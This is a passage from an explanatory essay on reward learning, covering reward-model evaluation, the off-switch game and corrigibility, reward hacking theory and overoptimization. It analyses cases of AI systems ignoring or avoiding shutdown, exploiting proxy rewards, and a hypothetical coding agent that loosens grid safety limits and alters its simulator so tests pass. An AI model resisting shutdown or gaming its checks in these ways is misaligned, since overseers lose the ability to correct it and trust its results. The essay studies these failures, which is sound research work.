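A trace can also be ambiguous. An arm that moves away from a laptop may also rise, so the network could learn height instead of distance. *Environment Edits* avoids this by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person moves an object, so that only the object can explain the change. Both approaches still need someone to realise what is missing and show it separately from everything else, which is much easier for distance from a laptop than for tact.

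### What test scores reveal about a language model's reward

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it scores the chosen answer higher in comparisons it was not trained on. Low accuracy is hard to interpret because people disagree. If 60 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, no reward model can predict more than 60 percent of their choices between the two, even if it accounts for everything each of them values.

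A reward model can score highly while leaving out something people value. Suppose people always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 90 percent of comparisons. A reward model that measures only length then gets 90 percent right, and the other 10 percent looks like ordinary disagreement. A policy that maximises this reward would pad its answers without making them more accurate.

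Benchmarks contain cues of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is correct. In the safety part, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal had the same label. In the Focus part, nine of the ten strongest cues involved length, formatting or similar structure. In the part on precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate cues held up. The search shows that a reward model could gain points from such cues, but not that any particular model does. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist. It also found biases related to answer order and to the styles of particular language models.

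Changing one aspect of an answer at a time can reveal flaws in a reward model that its accuracy doesn't show. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and tested them with altered versions of the answers. It identified six suspicious patterns, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on data built from these patterns made three reward models more robust to superficial cues. This method finds things that a model rewards but shouldn't, but it finds a value that the model ignores only if someone thinks to test for it.

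If no pair of answers differs on a value, accuracy can't measure whether the model has learned it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers sampled from several language models were too alike for standard methods to learn how people differ, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. A test set made from the same answers would have the same problem. Prompting the models for deliberately different answers helped considerably.

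Accuracy is also an average over people. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn what the majority prefers. Suppose the majority supplies 90 percent of the data, and the model correctly predicts 80 percent of the majority's choices but only 40 percent of the minority's. Its overall accuracy is 76 percent, which looks respectable, but it does worse than chance for the minority.

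Measuring accuracy for each person separately doesn't fully solve this. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes each user's reward as a direction in a model's feature space, and counts a comparison as correct if the chosen answer lies farther along that direction. Many directions can fit the same comparisons, so the paper uses synthetic users with known rewards to test whether its method recovers the right one. For real users, it checks whether a person's direction predicts their choices better than a random other user's. This check can show that the model has learned something specific to that person, but not that it has learned everything that matters to them.

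Asking people what they value is an unreliable way to learn what they reward. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded in their ratings. Their written comments were more informative. For example, people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Chen could estimate individual weights only poorly, because the typical participant had just six conversations.

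Accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't show how a reward model will behave in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark are a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. For RLHF, it calls a high score necessary but not sufficient. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of its abilities while the other collapsed.

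### Why uncertainty can be a reason to defer

If tests before deployment can miss a gap, people need to be able to correct a system afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a system uncertain about the reward has a reason to let them. In their game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows $U$, but the robot doesn't. The robot's objective is to maximise the person's reward, so it treats their decision as evidence about $U$.

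Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth 10 with 70 percent probability and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ on average. If the robot defers to a rational person, the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average. In general, if the action is worth $U$, deferring to a rational person is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

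A person who makes mistakes weakens this incentive. If they make the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring is worth $7 - 10e$, so the robot defers only if $e$ is below 30 percent. If it were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it would defer only if $e$ were below 5 percent. For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

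$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on $U$. The second is the loss if the person overruled the robot at random.

A robot can be right to ignore its off switch, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. A designer also can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

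The argument thus requires the robot to be appropriately uncertain and the person's decisions to be informative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is boundedly rational. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that people never request shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that designers have to build in the assumption that people's decisions are informative, since reward and rationality can't both be inferred from behaviour alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open what happens when the robot's model is wrong.

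### Disobedience from a missing feature

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines that question using a model in which a person gives an order at each step and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's reward. The robot then takes the action it considers best, which may not be the one ordered. With a correct model, the ideal robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

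In simulations with 10 actions and 10 relevant features, a robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and it still eventually gained the largest possible advantage over blind obedience. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, suppose the kitchen robot can choose paths that pass 10, 20 or 30 centimetres from the laptop, and laptop distance is its only feature. A positive weight makes the 30-centimetre path best, and a negative weight makes the 10-centimetre path best. The owner orders the 20-centimetre path because it is the lowest, but no weight makes that path best, so the robot never takes it. If the robot also had a feature for height, some weights would make that path best.

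A robot that uses maximum likelihood, with a generous limit on the size of the weights, will follow a person's first order whenever some candidate reward makes that order best. Milli and colleagues use this to test for missing features. Their robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action after fitting a reward to that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of 10 orders, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

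The test detects only large gaps in the robot's set of features. With 10 actions whose features are random, any nine features can be weighted to make any given action best. A robot that lacked one of the 10 relevant features would therefore pass.

### When every candidate approves

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a robot is uncertain about the reward but still ignores a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The off-switch game is a special case. In the paper's first example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In 10 percent of cases, a programming mistake reverses the sign of the $\theta$ term, so the robot values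 the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$.

The faulty robot doesn't know $\theta$, but it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person says about $\theta$ can change its choice. When $\theta = 1$, the true result is −50. This happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average is −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because being off is worth 0 and going on is worth more than that under both of the faulty robot's candidates. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the action is bad under some of its candidates. Here the true reward is outside the class and the action is good under every candidate, so uncertainty about which one is right gives the robot no reason to stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a similar problem for agents that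 maximise expected reward, where states that people regard as catastrophic have a positive proxy reward.

If the robot's code forces it to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will. Carey also considers giving the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This works if the robot would lose slightly by avoiding the switch, but fails if it would gain slightly.

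A robot can also pass the trial-period test and still be faulty. Suppose it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees the person repeat that action, predicts it perfectly, and then performs the bad version forever. Carey chose these examples to show what can happen, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would. They do show that a guarantee based on the off-switch game depends on the whole model being right, but people most need an off switch when the model is wrong. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

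### When there is nothing left to learn

Even without a programming error, deference may be temporary. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that has narrowed the possible rewards down to two, each equally likely. Suppose the best compromise scores 50 under either reward. If people shut the AI down, they would pursue the right reward themselves and score 70, so the AI prefers shutdown to acting on its current beliefs. But it may be able to score 100 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which reward is right, and then pursuing that one.

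Designing the AI so that it doesn't expect to learn any more from people would remove its reason to defer to them. If their behaviour carries no information about the reward, neither does their decision to shut it down. An AI that can't resolve its remaining uncertainty will maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. In either case it ends up with an effectively fixed reward, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

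Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, replied to this objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). His main argument was that the AI becomes certain of a terrible reward only if its designers gave the true one a probability of zero at the start. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the AI should propose it and let people decide, unless it is sure they would allow it, for instance because observing is completely harmless.

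Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence isn't worth collecting, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule anyone can now write down would by then have settled on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want but still wouldn't let them switch it off or edit the rule. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic concern that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one.

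Russell's second reply is sound if the true reward is in the class, because a rational person's wish to switch the AI off is then evidence that observing does harm. If every candidate reward implies that observing is harmless, Carey's objection still applies. But it is weaker while the AI has much to learn that only people can teach it, so uncertainty could make systems safer for some time, even if not indefinitely.

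Russell also argued that people could benefit even if the class doesn't contain the true reward. If it contains a reward so close to the true one that maximising it gives people 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. This is correct, but "close" here means low regret, and neither a good fit to people's choices nor a high benchmark score shows that regret is low.

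## How much harm a close proxy can do when optimised

Optimisation favours answers whose reward the proxy overstates, so a small typical error doesn't guarantee a small loss. The loss depends on the proxy's errors on the answers the optimised policy gives, and those answers may be rare in the data.

### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward $r^*$ for every possible answer. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the proxy and $\pi^*$ the best policy under the true reward, and let $\hat J$ and $J^*$ be the average rewards under the two functions. Then

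$$J^*(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J^*(\pi^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the proxy. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward. The loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit. If a bad answer is worth 0 and a good one slightly less than $2\varepsilon$, a proxy that overrates the bad answer by $\varepsilon$ and underrates the good one by $\varepsilon$ will rank the bad answer higher.

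The argument still works if both objectives include the same KL penalty. If training stops $\delta$ short of the highest possible proxy reward, the bound becomes $2\varepsilon + \delta$. Errors add up over many steps, so a per-step error of $\varepsilon$ allows a loss of up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step could lead to a loss of 2.

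*Correlated Proxies* (2024) notes that research on robust decision-making has assumed this kind of limit on the error in every state and action. The assumption is hard to check for a learned reward, because the data show errors only for the answers they contain.

### Rare answers and coverage

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in 10,000 times, and the proxy overstates that answer's reward by 50. This adds only $50/10{,}000 = 0.005$ to the average error, and a test set of 1,000 answers from the reference policy would include that answer only about 10 percent of the time. But a policy that always gives that answer is only $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats from the reference policy, and the proxy overstates its average reward by 50.

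Coverage is the extent to which the reference policy already gives the answers that the new policy gives. One way to measure it is the largest factor by which the new policy raises any answer's probability:

$$C(\pi) = \max_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat r - r^*| \;\le\; C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|\hat r - r^*|.$$

A low $C(\pi)$ means good coverage. In the example, $C(\pi)$ is 10,000, and multiplying it by the average error of 0.005 gives exactly 50. The earlier chain of inequalities bounds the loss at the sum $C(\pi^*) + C(\hat\pi)$ times the average error. If there are only four possible answers and the reference policy gives each a quarter of the time, neither $C(\pi^*)$ nor $C(\hat\pi)$ can exceed 4, so with an average error of 0.005 the loss is at most 0.04.

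A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage. A policy that gives the overstated answer 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, is only 0.036 nats away from it. Its $C(\pi)$ is 100, and the proxy overstates its reward by 0.5, a hundred times the average error. Requiring good coverage also limits how often the policy can give rare but excellent answers. If $C(\pi)$ is capped at 10 and the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 times, the new policy can give it at most once in 1,000.

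### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A reward class that lacks a feature produces systematic errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, such as an online platform's ad revenue and its users' well-being. People want more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. A robot maximises a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest.

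Their first theorem shows that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

In their main example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none of them can be negative, that revenue and quality start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. Utility is then 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and quality, optimising it at first raises utility, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the system keeps optimising, revenue and quality rise to 7.07, the other two fall to 0, and utility drops to 14.1.

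The second theorem gives conditions under which this loss can be arbitrarily large. For every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below $u$. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below $u$. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least $u$. The robot can still raise the proxy by lowering the omitted attribute further, and any state with a higher proxy value must have utility below $u$.

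Both conditions matter. Suppose revenue $a$ and well-being $b$ start at 0 and must satisfy $a + b \le 0$, and utility is $2 - e^{-a} - e^{-b}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. Trading 1 unit of well-being for 1 of revenue lowers utility from 0 to −1.1, and trading 5 units lowers it to −146. If well-being can't fall below −1, however, these trades can't lower utility past −1.1. And if utility were $2a + b$, every such trade would raise it.

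The result therefore doesn't imply that every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. The least diverse thing a recommender can do is show everyone the same content. The theorem is more worrying for systems that could affect people's health or survival, where the worst possible outcome is very bad. It also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, which isn't true when, for example, the same maintenance keeps a machine both productive and safe.

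### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a policy change that raises the proxy reward could lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen, and also the attic half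 the time, scores 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below cleaning only the attic even though the owner prefers it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such functions don't increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The proof needs only a set of policies with room for small changes in every direction, so the result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

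For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, they prove that some non-trivial unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they did, the only possible rankings would be the original order, its reverse and a tie. The theorem doesn't show that a reward learned from data will be unhackable.

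*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for an agent that has the right reward but a wrong model of its environment. Reversals are again essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Here, even a finite set doesn't guarantee that a useful model without reversals exists.

Unhackability is a very strict standard because a reversal of any size violates it. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2.1. A policy that gives the best answer 49 percent of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 1.029 on the proxy and 0.98 on the true reward. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1 on both. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is hackable, even though maximising it selects the best answer.

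Skalse and colleagues infer that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. The evidence for hackability is good, but it doesn't follow that optimising these rewards is unsafe. A proxy with a small error everywhere is usually hackable too, yet optimising it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict and suggest ignoring reversals below some size. *Correlated Proxies* also calls the definition too restrictive.

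### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward whose error is very small compared with the largest reward in the task can still lead to the worst possible policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state environment. The states are abstract, but we can think of a robot that repairs a machine.

At each step of waiting, there is a 1 percent chance that the machine needs a repair and the robot opens it. An open machine costs 1 per step in lost production. The robot can leave the machine open or finish the repair, which is worth 200 and returns it to waiting. If the robot always finishes the repair, it spends 98 percent of its time waiting, and the average reward per step is

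$$\frac{0.01 \times (200 - 1)}{1 + 2 \times 0.01} \approx 1.95.$$

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives an open machine a reward of 2 instead of −1. Under this proxy, always finishing the repair has an average reward of 1.98, while leaving the machine open forever has an average of 2. The robot that maximises the proxy leaves the machine open, and the average true reward falls to −1, the lowest possible.

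The actual average loss of 2.95 per step is within the uniform bound, which allows a loss of 6 because the proxy's largest error is 3. An error of 3 is small compared with the 200 for a repair, but not compared with 1.95, the best average the robot can achieve.

Marklund and colleagues consider proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each state. A state's value is the future reward it leads to, relative to the long-run average. In the repair example, putting just over 1.5 percent of the weight on value is enough to make the robot leave the machine open. They prove that for any fixed weight on value, however small, the optimal policy under the proxy has the worst possible average true reward if the final reward is large enough and the opportunities to earn it are rare enough.

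Preference learning can produce such mixtures. Suppose people judge a short clip by its rewards plus the value of the state in which it ends, but a Bradley–Terry model counts only the rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward for each state equals its value, up to a constant, if the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link all the states. For the repair robot, the fitted reward would be about 195 for an open machine and 198 for a completed repair, with waiting set to 0. Under this reward, leaving the machine open looks far better than waiting for the next repair.

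The error arises partly because the reward class contains only rewards for states. If the class also included rewards for actions, the learned reward could be 0 for finishing the repair and −2.95 for each step of leaving the machine open, and maximising it would lead to the right policy. The kitchen robot whose owner compared clips by regret is a similar case. But Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated a function of this kind.

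The problem also appears in practice. In a 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because the top rung kept earning proxy reward, while completing the level would have ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can often visit states that lead to high reward but have below-average reward themselves. An agent that works on a task over many steps can sometimes stay in a rewarding intermediate state, unlike a language model that gives one answer per prompt.

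### How much information a safe proxy might need

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues more broadly that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people value.

One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent that made random changes to the code would probably do less damage.

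The theorem compares two ways of acting without information about people's preferences. An agent that also knows nothing about its environment will probably achieve little, good or bad. Let $V_0$ be the best average true reward of such an agent. An agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one may transform the world in ways nobody wants. Let $\bar V$ be the best average true reward in that case, and $\bar\sigma$ its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. To avoid this, the proxy must satisfy

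$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward. $\text{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. Each outcome has an average probability, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these averages.

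A simple case from the paper shows how the proof works. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe. The outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, and the environment makes just one group attainable, so any given outcome is attainable in one environment out of a billion. The agent picks the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. Since the designer doesn't know in advance which group it will be, the proxy's top choice has to be safe in many of them. Raising the chance of a safe choice from one in a million to one half takes at least 9 bits per group, or 9 billion bits in total.

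That is about 1.1 gigabytes. Collecting that much from human comparisons would be impractical because each supplies at most one bit, but it is a small amount of text. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, though this is a rough estimate.

### Testing the assumptions of the catastrophe theorem

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about the others. But a person who objects to one blackout probably objects to most blackouts. The assumption also rules out the possibility that a short set of principles could express what people value. If one could, a proxy would never need more bits than those principles contain.

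A second version of the theorem groups outcomes that are known to have the same reward, and considers the attainability of each group instead of each outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not lower the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If each environment makes either all of a group's outcomes attainable or none of them, the group is no easier to attain than a single outcome.

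Now suppose the opposite, that each group contains a billion outcomes and each is attainable independently with a probability of one in a billion. The agent can then attain at least one of them in 63 percent of environments, and the bound falls from 9 billion bits to about 14. The task might take more than 14 bits in practice, but the theorem would no longer show that it is impractical. Real outcomes probably lie between these extremes.

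The symmetric prior is also questionable. It makes every outcome equally likely to be good before the designer supplies any information, but a future in which cities still have electricity and clean air is much more likely to be acceptable than a random arrangement of matter. A proxy that favoured futures resembling the present might therefore do fairly well without detailed information about anyone's preferences. $\bar V$ would then be higher, and the gap between $\bar V$ and $V_0$ might be small or absent. The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what an agent can attain, although people have adapted to value many things that their environment provides.

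The assumption of a fixed proxy has the largest effect in the simple case. The designer has to supply 9 billion bits only because they must choose the proxy before anyone knows which group of outcomes is attainable. If they could choose it after learning this, they would need only about 20 bits to identify a safe outcome in that group. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, but this helps only if the agent allows people to correct it.

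The theorem also requires an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective from modern industrial training. That may be true of the objectives, but developers usually stop training early and keep the model's weights fixed afterwards. They acknowledge that such a model doesn't explicitly optimise a reward for outcomes after deployment, and they do not establish when it would be safe. The theorem gives a precise reason to worry about very capable optimisers with a fixed objective, but it does not show that current reward models lead to catastrophe.

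### Defining a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophe is another weak point. In their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reject their earlier approach because it depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do, which isn't obvious. They also object to measuring performance only against the best possible policy. A recommender that raises utility from 16 to 18 falls 2 short of the best possible 20, but it still leaves people better off.

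Their new definition starts from the baseline value $V^\emptyset$, which is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The second reference point is the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with people's preferences. To make this precise, they use the sequence whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

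$$V \le \eta\, V^\perp + (1-\eta)\, V^\emptyset.$$

A robot that breaks a vase performs slightly below the baseline, which is catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has undone all of the baseline's benefits over the orthogonal value.

In one example, people move around a 48-by-48 grid where they want to be near one location and avoid another. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from their good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements they would make without the agent. The orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

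Marklund and colleagues give a more realistic example from the video game Minecraft, in which players build structures from blocks. A very short program can fill the world with random blocks, which would destroy a city people had built. They argue that no program that short could describe a city people want, or one designed to be as horrible as possible. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case. This argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

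The new definition barely changes the lower reference point in the catastrophe theorem. Under that theorem's assumptions, every outcome has the same expected reward, so any choice unrelated to people's preferences has the same expected value, whether a capable agent or a random process makes it. The two definitions can differ when some outcomes are better than others in ways that are easy to describe.

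### When an incomplete proxy is enough

An incomplete proxy can be safe if the robot leaves everything outside it unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, a designer can fill those values into the true utility function and use the result as the proxy. This proxy equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach. However, it is difficult to make a robot preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

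A proxy can also be safe for small changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on increasing it slightly. In the recommender example, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and quality and at 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Optimising a proxy that includes the two most sensitive attributes improves utility near the starting point if the robot doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, the robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and in the worst case it would be best to switch it off immediately.

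People can extend these gains by changing the proxy as sensitivities change. If the robot also leaves omitted attributes alone, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly choosing a proxy with the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best possible state. The proof assumes diminishing returns and costs that don't fall as attributes increase. People must also know the current sensitivities, which is hard for attributes such as community well-being, and be able to change the proxy before the robot optimises it too far.

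Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can make even a very uninformative proxy useful. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available without information, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves from that choice. If some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy with no more than that amount beats $V_0$ at some level of optimisation. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

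The proof uses a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. A little optimisation makes policies with higher proxy rewards slightly more likely. The noise has no effect on average, so the small contribution from the true reward improves the result. Systematic errors don't cancel like this. Suppose the recommender's revenue and quality were equal to each other and already above 5, and its diversity and well-being were also equal to each other. Raising revenue and quality at the expense of diversity and well-being would then lower utility from the first step.

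## Measuring overoptimization in experiments

An experimenter has to measure the true reward repeatedly during training to see when a learned reward starts to do harm. Human judges are too slow and expensive for that, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a large reward model, called a gold reward model. Its scores count as the true reward, and it can score any answer at any time. Nearly all studies of overoptimization up to 2025 relied on such synthetic setups, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025).

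### A reward model in place of people

The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held out 10 percent for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The labels contain no noise, because the answer with the higher gold score is always marked as preferred. The team then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded its proxy and gold scores.

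The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers without changing the policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy. In both cases, the KL divergence from the initial policy measures how far optimisation has gone.

For best-of-n, the divergence has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. If there are no ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random answer, and the best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$, so

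$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, so drawing sixty times as many answers adds only about 4 nats.

### Where the curves peak

As optimisation continues, the gold score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold scores:

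$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score climb faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. Each method has its own values of both. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
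| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

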